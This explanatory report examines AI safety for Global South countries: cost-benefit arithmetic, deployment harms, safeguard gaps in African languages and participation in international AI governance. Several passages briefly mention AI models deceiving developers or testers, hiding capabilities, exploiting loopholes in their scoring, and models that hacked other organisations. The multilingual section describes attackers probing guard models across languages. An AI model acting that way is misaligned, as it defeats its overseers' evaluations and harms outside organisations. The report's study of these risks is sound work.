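Economists call something a luxury if people spend a larger share of their income on it as they get richer. If AI safety is a luxury, poor governments are sensible to leave it until later, much as many countries cleaned up their rivers only after industrialising.

Iluobe and Selvan reply that harms such as disinformation are already here and that dependence on foreign technology is building up now. Once a state has chosen its suppliers, infrastructure and standards, it will find them hard to change.

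A better argument for addressing catastrophic risk early rests on growth rates. Even at 4.9 per cent a year, the World Bank's optimistic figure, an economy takes more than 14 years to double in size. Abungu and colleagues, writing in 2024, expected highly capable AI within five to ten years. A country that treats safety as a luxury and waits to become rich before it thinks about loss of control might well start after the most important decisions have been made.

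Iluobe and Selvan also reply that politics creates part of the trade-off between safety and opportunity. They argue that African discussion of AI tends to be very optimistic and that large technology companies influence which issues governments prioritise. ICTworks' *Sovereign AI* gives two examples. Nigeria's strategy lists Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon as stakeholders in formulating it. Kenya's names Microsoft, Google, Meta and Nvidia as investors, and states that the country's AI sector relies heavily on money and support from international organisations and private companies.

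These examples show that the companies had access, but their influence is harder to prove. Both strategies scored fairly high on safety in Iluobe and Selvan's ratings, so the companies don't seem to have kept safety out. They may have affected which kinds of safety the strategies included, but finding out would require earlier drafts or accounts from the officials who wrote them.

Iluobe and Selvan conclude that the trade-off between innovation and safety is "largely artificial", which may be true of many rules. Their conclusion applies less well to budgets, because a ministry cannot spend the same money on both.

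### An illustrative calculation

In an example with made-up numbers, a country has a GDP of $100 billion, and an AI catastrophe would cost it 20 years of output, or $2 trillion. Its government can spend $10 million on reducing the risk, or it can put the money into health or power supply, where each dollar would bring five dollars in benefits, for a total of $50 million.

With Δp again standing for the cut in the probability of catastrophe, safety is the better choice if:

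Δp × $2 trillion > $50 million

Δp > 1/40,000

So the safety spending is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 40,000, or 0.0025 percentage points. How hard that is depends on how likely catastrophe already is. If the chance is 1 per cent, the $10 million has to remove one four-hundredth of the global risk. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it has to remove a quarter of that risk, which seems very unlikely.

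| Who pays | Return on the alternative | Benefits given up | Cut in risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country pays $10 million | 5 times the cost | $50 million | 1 in 40,000 |
| One country pays $10 million | 10 times the cost | $100 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| 50 countries pay $200,000 each | 5 times the cost | $50 million in total | 1 in 2 million |

If the alternative use of the money has twice the return, spending on AI risk must reduce that risk by twice as much to be worthwhile for the country. This matters because the poorest countries often have the best unmet uses for money. At five dollars a student, $10 million would pay for Rori to teach two million children, if the cost and results held at that scale.

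Cooperation has the opposite effect. Suppose 50 identical countries share the $10 million cost. Together they give up the same $50 million in benefits but stand to lose $100 trillion in a catastrophe, so they need only one-fiftieth of the risk reduction that one country would need alone. If each country instead pays the full $10 million, their combined $500 million must cut the risk by 1 in 40,000, which is the same 1 in 2 million for every $10 million spent.

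Each country would do better if the other 49 paid and it did not. If the $500 million fund cuts the risk by 1 in 40,000 and one member leaves, the risk rises by about 1 in 2 million. That costs the departing country $1 million in expectation, while its clinics and power lines gain $50 million. A coalition therefore needs either a way to hold its members to their promises or an outside funder.

The example counts only money, leaving out the lives that a catastrophe would take and the future generations who might never exist. Including them would lower the cut in risk needed to justify the spending, perhaps enormously. But if every possible future person counts, almost any reduction in risk looks worth the cost, and the calculation no longer gives a minister much help in dividing a budget. Health spending also saves lives, which the $50 million may not fully capture.

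The calculation also values output in 20 years' time as highly as output today. Discounting at 5 per cent a year would reduce the loss to about $1.25 trillion and raise the required change in probability to about 1 in 25,000. A more serious problem is that nobody can measure a change of 1 in 40,000 in a probability that experts dispute so widely, so the calculation is more useful for comparing options than for deciding on one.

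The programme's effect on AI adoption could matter more than any of this. Suppose AI would add 0.8 percentage points a year to the country's growth, as in the World Bank's optimistic scenario, and the safety programme delayed adoption by a year. Output would be about 0.8 per cent, or $800 million, lower in every later year. Counting the loss from only one of those years raises the requirement from 1 in 40,000 to about 1 in 2,350. But if the programme made adoption easier, it could pay for itself even if there were never going to be a catastrophe.

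### Whether safety slows adoption

Some advocates think safety makes adoption easier. In a commentary for the American think tank Brookings, *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue that people take up technology they trust and that investors prefer countries with clear, stable rules. Wiaterek and Perlo (2025) call the choice between safety and innovation a false dichotomy in *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries*. Wiaterek and Perlo worked on both pieces, so these are not independent arguments.

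The Brookings commentary relies mostly on historical evidence. For example, Wiaterek and colleagues argue that M-PESA, a Kenyan service for sending money by phone, was widely adopted because its security and institutional backing reassured users. This is good evidence that people want a payment service to keep their money safe. But M-PESA was also useful to people without bank accounts, and one success isn't enough to determine how much of its growth came from security.

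The Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines cost more than $2 billion and never operated. Wiaterek and colleagues use it to show what happens when a country ignores local risks. A sceptic could instead see an argument for paying less attention to safety, because the Philippines paid for a power station and got no power. Which reading is right depends on whether better planning would have produced a working plant.

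The most persuasive case is Costa Rica, where criminals attacked more than 20 government agencies in 2022 with ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays. The government declared a national emergency, and the attack cost about 2.4 per cent of annual GDP. For the $100 billion country in the illustrative example, a loss of the same share of GDP would be $2.4 billion, or 240 times its safety budget.

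Wiaterek and colleagues also write in the commentary that cybercrime cost African nations 10 per cent of their GDP in 2021, or $4.12 billion. This estimate is unreliable. The two numbers can't both be right, since $4.12 billion is about 1 per cent of South Africa's GDP alone.

Vergara Cobos, Cakir and Mei Zahav (2026) provide broader statistical evidence in *Who Gains from Cybersecurity Preparedness?*, a World Bank working paper on growth in different sectors of the economy. They conclude that investment in digital infrastructure may bring larger and more resilient growth when a country also has effective cybersecurity. The effects were slightly larger in high-income countries, which doesn't fit well with the idea that poorer countries have the most to gain, but the results do support spending on digital security in general.

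The argument about trust is weaker. Wiaterek and colleagues themselves say that public trust in AI is already high across the Global Majority. If so, safety work can't raise that trust much, though it might prevent a scandal that would destroy it. The World Bank lists legal and ethical concerns among the key barriers to adoption. But when it asked firms in six developing countries why they didn't use AI, the main reasons were lack of knowledge and high cost, ahead of regulation and worries about privacy or security. So neither safety rules nor the lack of them currently seems to be the main obstacle to businesses using AI.

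None of these cases involves loss of control. A bank in Nairobi will get more use from a chatbot that doesn't leak customer data, but it gains little this year from a test of whether a frontier model would deceive its developers. The two kinds of safety overlap most clearly in cybersecurity. Staff who defend a country's networks against criminals might also be the first to notice an AI agent breaking in. If the $10 million in the illustrative example also prevented $25 million of ordinary damage, the required cut in catastrophic risk would halve, to 1 in 80,000. A government that doubts the catastrophic risk could therefore still consider the team worth funding.

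### Who could test a model or handle an incident

Many poorer countries do not have an incident response team, a group of specialists who help to contain a cyberattack, restore systems and warn other possible victims. High-income countries have 500 of these teams and low-income countries have six, according to Global Issues. It reported that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited the figures from the *World Development Report 2026* before the Barbados summit in November.

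The World Bank counts 25 low-income countries, so at least 19 must have no team. The contrast is a little less stark than it looks, because the 500 teams average several per high-income country and probably include some that serve a single industry or company. The comparison also leaves out middle-income countries such as India, Brazil and Kenya, where most people in the Global South live, and it doesn't measure how good the teams are.

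Fairly poor states can set up such teams. *Digital First Responders* (de Salins and Collett, 2024) explains to policymakers in developing countries how to establish and run one, including costs and staffing. The World Bank's *Trust by Design* (2026) lists new national teams in Bhutan, Bangladesh, Sierra Leone and the Kyrgyz Republic. These teams will have many incidents to handle. Disclosed cyber incidents in Latin America and the Caribbean have grown by an average of 25 per cent a year since 2014, according to the World Bank's *Beyond just IT*, though some of that growth may reflect better reporting.

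A response team would have limited power in an AI catastrophe. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's systems, the team could disconnect the hospital from the internet and restore its records, but it couldn't switch off a model running in a data centre in California. It would help by limiting local damage and passing on early warnings.

Testing a frontier model is harder because a government needs access to the model, computing power, and people who know how a system might hide what it can do. The UN panel and Gill have both pointed out that many countries lack that capacity. In poorer economies, more than half of the government agencies that the World Bank surveyed had no way to evaluate the performance of their AI. Agencies that can't evaluate ordinary AI tools are unlikely to find out whether a frontier model is deceiving its testers.

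Reviewing someone else's test results costs less than running the tests, but it still takes expertise and time. The International Monetary Fund rates countries' preparedness for AI from 0 to 1, based on infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Vota reports that advanced economies average 0.68, emerging markets 0.46 and low-income countries 0.32. These scores measure general readiness to use AI, so they only roughly indicate whether a ministry could judge a claim about loss of control.

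South Africa shows that the problem isn't confined to the poorest states. It has some of the continent's strongest universities, yet its government withdrew a draft national AI policy in April 2026. Officials had used AI tools to help write it, and the tools had invented some of the citations, according to ICTworks. A ministry that published invented citations could easily miss a subtle error in a company's 200-page safety report.

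Outside money would help, and the UN Secretary-General has called for a $3 billion fund to build AI capacity in developing countries. But training people takes years, and a small ministry may have only one or two officials who follow AI. Time they spend on a risk report leaves less for procurement, data protection or the next investment summit. That lost time won't appear in the budget, but it could matter more than the $10 million.

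Governments with limited capacity can still act when a harm is visible and an existing law covers it. Senegal's data protection commission blocked an attempt to monitor employees with facial recognition, and the Philippines temporarily blocked the chatbot Grok over sexually explicit images until it had stronger safeguards. The World Bank recommends this approach, together with voluntary industry standards, for countries that can't yet enforce new AI laws. This is sensible advice for privacy and fraud, but to prevent loss of control over AI, a regulator would have to act before there was a victim, usually against a company in another country, and often on evidence that only the company could see.

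## Disagreement over which harms matter most

Some researchers in the Global South think the main problem with AI safety is that the field's leaders are measuring the wrong dangers, which more money and trained staff would not fix. Some make the milder claim that safety tests leave out harms that poorer countries already suffer. Others go further and argue that talk of future AI draws attention away from injustice today, and that the companies warning about future AI profit from those warnings.

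### Model risk and deployment risk

Liz Orembo, who works at Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, made the milder case in Tech Policy Press in July 2026, separating model risk from deployment risk. Model risk comes from what an AI system can do, such as deceive people, help with a biological weapon or act on its own. Deployment risk arises once an institution uses a system in a particular society, and includes discrimination, surveillance, language failures and decisions people cannot challenge.

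Orembo gives four examples of harms she calls existential because of their "slow violence": a credit-scoring system that quietly shuts informal workers out of finance, a digital identity programme that citizens cannot meaningfully refuse, an automated welfare system that offers no appeal, and a medical translation model that fails in a language nobody tested it on. Such translation failures can be deadly. The UN's scientific panel reported machine translations that turned antibiotics into insecticides. Orembo also says that worries about frontier models are legitimate.

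Her main claim is that a model can pass every frontier safety test and still do harm in another country, because the institutions and people around it are different. Safety rules tend to assume working courts, strong data protection authorities, reliable electricity and a press that exposes failures. A company's transparency report may lead to a lawsuit in a country that has all of these, but to nothing in a country without them.

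Frontier tests are almost certainly incomplete, since a test for knowledge of bioweapons can't reveal whether a welfare office hears appeals. But to show that the tests target the wrong dangers, a critic would also need to argue that deployment risks are more serious, or that work on frontier models takes resources away from addressing them. Orembo mostly asks for additions: African languages in international tests, and a regional safety institute, run through the African Union, that could examine imported systems.

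Partnership on AI's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (2026) says that the practice of checking whether AI is trustworthy arose mainly in advanced economies, which left many risks in developing countries unaddressed. *The AI Safety Conversation Is Missing 1.4 Billion People*, an essay by an AI practitioner in Ibadan, Nigeria, objects that people in Oxford and Berkeley wrote the field's main texts and that the field's assumptions come from rich places. The University of Cape Town's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025) treats who "bears the brunt" as a critical question. It asks whose water cools a data centre and whose job disappears when a call centre adopts chatbots.

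### The charge of distraction

At an online event in February 2025, Ben Kereopa-Yorke, then a master's student at the University of New South Wales, called the AI safety movement "a form of technological theology" that pursued undefined futures and ignored present harms (Brookings transcript, *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety*, 2025). Speaking for Oceania, where rising seas threaten whole countries, he said that data centres were draining the region's water and power. He also compared technology companies' treatment of the region's digital spaces to *terra nullius*, the colonial doctrine that inhabited land belonged to nobody.

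Kereopa-Yorke said the movement had failed because of what it neglected, though he did not call its goals unimportant. In his view, AI safety should mean accountability for the effects AI has today, and communities should decide for themselves what they need protection from.

The other panellists also wanted a broader idea of safety, but not all of them saw frontier AI as a distraction. Maia Levy Daniel, who covered Latin America, said that Spanish has no perfect translation of "AI safety" and that the region's bills concentrate on bias, privacy and transparency. Craig Ramlal of the University of the West Indies listed data sovereignty, climate disasters and jobs in tourism and call centres, and said he didn't blame other countries for protecting their own interests. Grace Chege of ILINA, a research programme in Africa, defined AI safety as preventing harm to society from frontier systems,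 including present risks that could grow.

Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy gave an example of how frontier models could worsen a problem that poor people in Southeast Asia already face. Scam centres in countries such as Myanmar and Cambodia already involve hundreds of thousands of people as operators, and more capable models could help these criminal networks clone voices and automate fraudulent messages.

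*Whose Safety?* (2026) reports a "complete absence" of attempts to address anti-Blackness and racial harm in the AI safety research literature, even as AI safety has come to dominate AI politics and institutions. If that is right, the omission is serious, but it doesn't prove that frontier risk displaced work on racial harm, because researchers also study racial bias under headings such as fairness and ethics. Showing displacement would require evidence that money, staff or political time moved from racial harm to frontier risk.

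Critics also suspect the motives behind the warnings. Kereopa-Yorke talked of "techno saviors" who conjure up fears of digital gods. A company that says its product could end the world is also advertising the product's power. Strict rules might also keep out smaller competitors, which was David Sacks's objection to Amodei's plan. Some people distrust governments too. When India was considering an AI safety institute, a commentator for the Carnegie Endowment (2024) often heard people ask whether the only reason was that the West wanted one.

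These suspicions are reasonable, but they don't settle whether the warnings are true, and some company behaviour is hard to explain as marketing. Chandran (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere* that OpenAI became the first major AI company to voluntarily pause training on a model over safety concerns. The pause came after its models had hacked other organisations. A pause can win goodwill, but it also costs money and draws attention to an embarrassing failure.

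Companies can also profit from optimism about AI. Kraprayoon wondered whether Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used for AI, was acting as a travelling salesman in Southeast Asia by encouraging every country to build data centres. A minister who discounts an AI company's warnings as self-interested should discount a chipmaker's promises for the same reason. Ministers should check both against independent evidence, but Orembo points out that this is difficult because safety institutes can examine frontier models only through voluntary arrangements with the companies that build them.

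### What the replies answer

One reply to the critics is that the same testing bodies can work on both kinds of harm. A team that can test a model for signs of deception could also check whether it translates dosage instructions correctly into Lingala. This works well for Orembo's medical example and fairly well for credit scoring, where an auditor could compare refusal rates for formal and informal workers. It does much less for welfare decisions and digital identity. If people have no legal right to appeal a welfare decision or refuse a digital identity, even a perfect test of the software won't help them, because they need a legislature or a court to give them that right.

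A second reply is that losing control of AI would also harm countries that never chose to build it. In the Brookings essay *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?*, Chege argues that African countries can't ignore AI safety even though they don't lead AI development, especially as capabilities grow. Wiaterek and colleagues add that risks will probably fall hardest on states with the fewest resources to absorb a shock.

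That is a reply to people who think frontier AI is a problem only for rich countries. Kereopa-Yorke could accept it and still object that the catastrophe, unlike the water shortage, is uncertain.

Defenders of the safety agenda can also point out that present harms do not make later ones less likely. An unfair credit score in Nairobi is no evidence that a future model will obey its developers, so the existence of ordinary harms is no reason to dismiss extreme risks. But a possible catastrophe in 2030 also doesn't make it less urgent to feed a family that has wrongly lost its benefits.

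Some writers treat present and future harms from AI as a single problem. *Epistemic Exclusion of the Hausa Language in AI Safety* argues that missing safeguards in Hausa, one of Nigeria's main languages, harm people now and will also leave blind spots in AI governance when the stakes are highest. The argument is persuasive for languages, but it is hard to see how it would extend to AI's water use.

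None of these replies removes the competition for money and for the time of the few officials who follow AI. A testing institute with staff for both jobs would still have to decide which test to run first.

The severity of the competition for resources depends on where they come from. The British government and a Canadian development agency supported part of the work on *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes safety tests suited to African conditions. If those donors would otherwise have paid for a different AI safety study, welfare claimants lost nothing. But foreign donors then choose the questions, which is close to what Kereopa-Yorke objected to. Officials' time is harder to protect than money because nobody can earmark it.

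Attention to one AI harm doesn't always reduce attention to others. When leaders discussed AI at the UN in September 2026, soon after the hacking incidents, many from poorer countries asked for technology and fair access. Alarm about frontier models may have given these concerns a larger audience.

### The African agenda

Two groups of researchers have tried to combine the agendas. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) start from Africa's present vulnerabilities, such as election deepfakes, foreign control of data, scarce computing power, job losses and environmental damage. They also note that no African country hosted a dedicated AI safety institute.

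Their plan has five points:

- policy that puts first the human rights of the people most vulnerable to AI's social and economic harms
- an African AI safety institute
- public education about AI
- an early warning system, with tests in more than 25 African languages
- an annual forum on AI safety and security at the level of the African Union

The institute and the early warning system could cover both frontier models and local failures, but none of the five points is specific to loss of control, and the plan does not specify how the institute would divide its time. The plan is best understood as an agenda for deploying AI that leaves room for work on frontier risks.

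Some of the institutions are appearing. Segun presented the paper at a webinar in September 2025, according to Research ICT Africa. The Global Center on AI Governance, where Segun and Adams work, has since reported on an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security and the launch of a Global South Network on Trustworthy AI. According to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, the network began at the AI summit in India in February 2026.

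### Safety tests for African conditions

Ireri and colleagues instead begin with severe risks from frontier AI and ask which of them a test designed in California or London would miss. Their concern is practical, because frontier models are already being introduced into weak systems. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million project to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries, yet only 40 per cent of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity.

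Ireri and colleagues count a risk as severe if it meets three conditions. It must threaten to kill or gravely injure thousands of people or to cost a country 5 per cent of its annual GDP, the harm must be sudden, and the harm must be something that would not have happened without frontier AI. They also count hundreds of deaths within weeks as critical harm. They based these numbers partly on human-caused disasters, including Côte d'Ivoire's post-election crisis of 2010, when at least 3,000 people died over five months.

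The most original part is the economic threshold, set at 5 per cent of a country's annual output. Leading AI companies define catastrophic damage as hundreds of billions of dollars. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6 per cent of Britain's annual output, and Britain could probably borrow to cover it. The same loss would be about 150 per cent of Kenya's output, and recovery might take decades. The 5 per cent rule would put the threshold at $180 billion for Britain, $6.5 billion for Kenya and about $40 million for São Tomé and Príncipe. The companies' figure is therefore roughly what the rule would give for a large, rich country.

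The criticism of a single dollar threshold is a good one, but it may have only a modest effect on testing. The companies also count thousands of deaths as catastrophic, wherever they occur. Measuring losses relative to the size of a country's economy would mainly add disasters that ruin an economy without killing many people. It would also shift the focus somewhat away from existential risk, since a $40 million loss in São Tomé would be terrible there but barely noticeable elsewhere.

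Ireri and colleagues suggest looking for severe risks by working backwards from harms that have already happened. Researchers would separate the hazard (the source of danger) from the vulnerability (the weakness that lets it do damage) and the exposure (the people and systems it can reach), then ask where frontier AI could make the outcome much worse. Ireri and colleagues give the example of the World Health Organization's global malaria eradication campaign, which began in 1955. It succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where health systems were weaker and far more people were exposed.

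They then match four methods of modelling threats to African conditions:

- Reference class forecasting looks at what happened in similar past cases. It needs only desk research, so it suits groups with little money.
- Structured expert elicitation collects probability estimates from specialists. AI experts could estimate what a model will be able to do, while African health officials and conflict analysts estimate what would follow locally.
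- Scenario planning tests policies against several possible futures. One scenario might involve AI-written incitement that reaches people without internet access by radio or text message.
- System-theoretic process analysis looks for failures of control. A power cut might disable a warning system, or a poor connection might stop a person from overriding an AI agent.

For countries in conflict, they recommend combining several methods and testing whether a model would write incitement that exploits local ethnic divisions.

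Ireri and colleagues found no specifically African mechanism for misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They argue that developers everywhere use the same training methods and similar model designs, so a model that learns to exploit loopholes in its scoring will do so "in Lagos or London". The environment does differ, and unfamiliar languages, sparse data and unreliable infrastructure can reveal faults that stayed hidden during training. The argument is theoretical, and they did not test it. If it holds, a company in San Francisco has a selfish reason to pay for testing in Nairobi, because a fault discovered there could matter to users anywhere.

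Cost is a barrier, though perhaps a lower one than the paper suggests. The paper says a project needing 50 million tokens (the chunks of text that models process) could cost $6,000 a month at a minimum price of $10 per million. But 50 million tokens would cost $500 at that price, and $6,000 would be the total for a year. Testing several models would cost more, and hardware to run large open models could cost from $40,000 to over $300,000. The paper recommends using cheap models for the easy cases and pooling demand for computing power.

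The proposal only partly joins the two agendas. It takes African conditions as seriously as Orembo does, but its requirement of sudden harm excludes most of the harms she describes. Unfair credit scores, compulsory digital identity and welfare decisions without appeal cause harm slowly. Only the medical translation failure could qualify, and only if it killed many people within a short time. Ireri and colleagues say that slow harms need different methods, which is fair, but someone else will have to fund those methods.

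### How well safeguards work in other languages

Researchers have measured the gap most directly by comparing languages. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested models in English and ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and isiZulu. They used an AI model to write realistic local scenarios, each with two harmless and two harmful requests, and then translated the requests by machine. Native speakers checked the scenarios, labels and translations. This produced about 2,000 requests per language.

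Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then scored a selection of models from 0 to 100 on how well their answers handled safety and risk.

| Model | African languages | English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 19.0 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 22.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 46.3 | 82.2 | 35.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 43.8 |

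The first two models are closed, so people can use them only through the company, while anyone can download the other four. The scores are quality ratings, so Llama's 32.2 does not mean it gave harmful answers 68 per cent of the time. OpenAI made both the judge and the winning model, which could have helped the winner, although people checked a sample of the judgements.

Even with those cautions, the gap between models is clear. The best closed model was nearly as safe in African languages as in English, while the small open models were far worse. The World Bank hopes many poor countries will use small models, because they can run cheaply on a phone without an internet connection, so poorer users may get less protection.

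Poor language skills can also make a model look safer than it is. Azime and colleagues often saw models fail to help with a harmful request because the answer was garbled or incomplete, which they call "incidental non-assistance". Llama's language quality averaged 8.4 out of 100 in African languages, against 74.1 in English. A test that counted only harmful answers would record some of these garbled answers as successful refusals. If a developer later improved the model's Hausa without changing its safeguards, the model might become more dangerous.

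Guard models, which screen requests for other AI systems, also performed poorly. Nearly half of those tested scored 53 per cent or lower at telling safe requests from harmful ones in African languages, when guessing would score about 50. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), another test of safeguards in African languages, found that every family of models scored highest in English, and it calls English results a "deceptive ceiling".

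Other sources report similar problems beyond Africa. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, by Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, draws on 207 studies and reports that harmful output rose from 1 per cent in English to 35 per cent in languages such as Hausa, Igbo and Javanese. Those figures probably come from older models, and the results for GPT-5.6 Luna suggest that the best systems have much improved. UNDP's *Building Safer AI for All Languages* says that safeguards work less well in less-resourced languages, and that AI can cost up to five times as much to use in them as in English. That would also make testing in those languages more expensive.

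This problem looks fixable. Azime and colleagues trained a small guard model on their own data, and it performed about as well as models up to 30 times its size. A regional institute could probably afford to run something similar, and Segun and Adams call for this kind of work in their fourth point.

The results are strong evidence for Orembo's deployment risk but weaker evidence about catastrophic risk. A person who wanted help with a biological weapon would need a capable model, and the gap was small in the most capable model tested. A weak model might agree to help in Wolof but produce instructions that nobody could follow. The remaining danger is that an attacker can use translation software and try many languages, and needs to succeed only once. AfriGuard mostly used direct requests, so it can't show how well a frontier model would resist such a persistent attacker.

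## Who takes part in international decisions on AI

A government that wants safety tests in its own languages, or a different list of dangers, has to persuade the people who write the tests and the rules. Since 2023 those people have met at a series of summits, in a network of state testing bodies and, from 2026, at the UN. Few Global South governments took part at first, but most do now. Extreme risk was most prominent when the fewest of them took part, though one change may not have caused the other.

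Most of what these meetings produce can only loosely be called decisions. According to the Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory*, no binding rules govern AI worldwide. The only binding treaty comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, and the strongest global texts are UN General Assembly resolutions and a recommendation by UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. The meetings still matter because officials there influence which risks people test for and which phrases lawmakers later copy.

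### The summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The British government hosted the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It chose the guests and made frontier AI the subject. One round table was entirely about loss of control. Twenty-eight countries signed the agreement published there (eNCA, *UN chief leads calls for 'united' response to AI threats*), about one in seven UN members. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African signatories. In Southeast Asia, Singapore chaired a session, but Thailand and Vietnam were absent (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2025, *AI safety needs Southeast Asia’s expertise and engagement*).

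South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. They added innovation and inclusion to the theme, but severe risk remained central. Sixteen AI companies promised to define the level of risk at which they would stop developing or releasing a model.

Extreme risk lost its place at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. France chaired the meeting with India as co-chair, and replaced "safety" in the title with "action". In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review essay on global AI governance, Chesterman (2026) reports that many attendees found the summit more like a trade show than a forum on managing AI.

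India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the first held in the Global South. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the audience that a few countries or billionaires could not decide AI's future alone, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026). That week, Quintin Chou-Lambert, who leads AI work in the UN's technology office, said that over 100 countries had joined discussions that began with a narrow focus at Bletchley, Digital Watch reported.

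Frontier companies also made promises at the New Delhi summit. Abhishek Singh, who helped lead the summit for the Indian government, said the companies had agreed to share data on how people use their models and to measure the models' performance in many languages. Those promises could help close the gap in safeguards between English and other languages. The Seoul promises were meant to stop the release of dangerous models, which the New Delhi promises would not do.

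The New Delhi programme still included safety. The Government of India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* describes a session where ministers and AI safety experts discussed how developing economies could shape safety standards together instead of adopting other countries' rules. The session was the last event in a series on international safety coordination. In the Hariri Foundation's view, safety moved out of the political summits and into technical testing and the UN, while the summits turned to computing power, data and capacity.

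### The safety institutes and the two scientific bodies

The technical work happens largely in a network of AI safety institutes. Its founding members in November 2024 were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Seema Malhotra, a British minister, said in Geneva in July 2026 that Britain chairs the network.

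Kenya is the network's only African member. According to Digital Watch, Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said in New Delhi that the country was the only member from the Global South. That is correct if Singapore is not counted as part of the Global South.

Members run joint tests. In one, they agreed on a common method, each covered different languages, and they compared the results. Xinhua Lu, an Australian researcher who described the test in Geneva, said it produced richer evidence than any single country could. A member can therefore include its own languages in tests of the leading models, which is close to what critics of the safety agenda want.

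Liz Orembo, writing in Tech Policy Press, calls Kenya's membership in the network an encouraging first step but says the country still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems, contribute test questions and run tests independently. She also thinks countries outside the network lose the chance to shape the safety agenda. Most of them could not join on equal terms anyway, because they have no institute to represent them.

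More countries have a say in the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. More than 30 countries and international bodies nominated advisers, but the British government provides the secretariat. The report gives extreme risk a prominent place because it covers only general-purpose AI and concentrates on the most advanced systems. In New Delhi, Singh complained that identifying these risks is not enough. Countries also need the tools to measure and address them, and most existing tests are in English.

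The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a wider remit and membership. Its members come from around the world and serve as individuals, so no government holds a seat. Guterres called it the first global, fully independent scientific body of its kind, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). Its co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, and Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*.

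The Panel, though broader, still warned of extreme risk. According to a United Nations summary, its first report said that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users". The report also covered mistranslated medicine labels and the concentration of computing power. Bengio leads both efforts, so their agreement on catastrophic risk is not fully independent confirmation.

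### Where the figure of 118 countries comes from

The best-known statistic about exclusion is that 118 countries took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives, while seven countries took part in all of them. It comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of a group of experts whom Guterres had convened. They counted a country as taking part if it had endorsed the relevant document or, in one case, joined the drafting group. The seven initiatives were:

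- the AI Principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries (2019)
- the G20 AI principles (2019)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group (2022)
- the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial declaration (2024)

The seven countries in all of them were Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States. The countries in the fewest are mostly in the Global South.

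| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 of 54 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 | 0% |

The finding that only seven countries joined all seven initiatives partly reflects which initiatives were sampled. One was a G7 statement, which only the G7's members could endorse, so no more than seven countries could have joined all seven. Two other countries joined six, which must have been all but the G7 statement. Without that statement, nine countries would have taken part in everything. The number that joined none would still be 118, because every G7 member also joined the other initiatives.

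The figure of 118 countries is more reliable, but people often overstate what it shows. The advisory body wanted to measure representation outside the UN, so it left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. It also left out purely regional efforts, and did not count a country as represented just because it belonged to the African Union or the EU. The 118 countries were missing from the smaller groups where much of the early work took place, but not from all discussion of AI.

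The count of 118 countries probably understates how many took no part in discussions of extreme risk. Only the Bletchley and Seoul declarations came from meetings mainly about frontier AI. A country that endorsed the OECD's general principles was not counted among the 118, even if it had never discussed loss of control.

Later accounts differ on the figure and its source. Costa Rica's science minister attributed it in July 2026 to the Scientific Panel, and said the 118 states were "not meaningfully engaged" in the main international discussions. The Hariri Foundation credits UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Chesterman, who was the advisory body's principal researcher, writes of "fully a hundred" states. The original count dates from September 2024, before the Paris and New Delhi summits, so it is a poor description of attendance in 2026.

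### The Global Dialogue

The advisory body proposed a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue to fill the gap, and the General Assembly created both in 2025. According to Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026), exclusive clubs, company standards and a patchwork of national policies had been filling that gap until then. All UN member states could attend the Dialogue's first meeting, on 6 and 7 July 2026, as could accredited companies, universities and civil society groups. Diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia chaired it.

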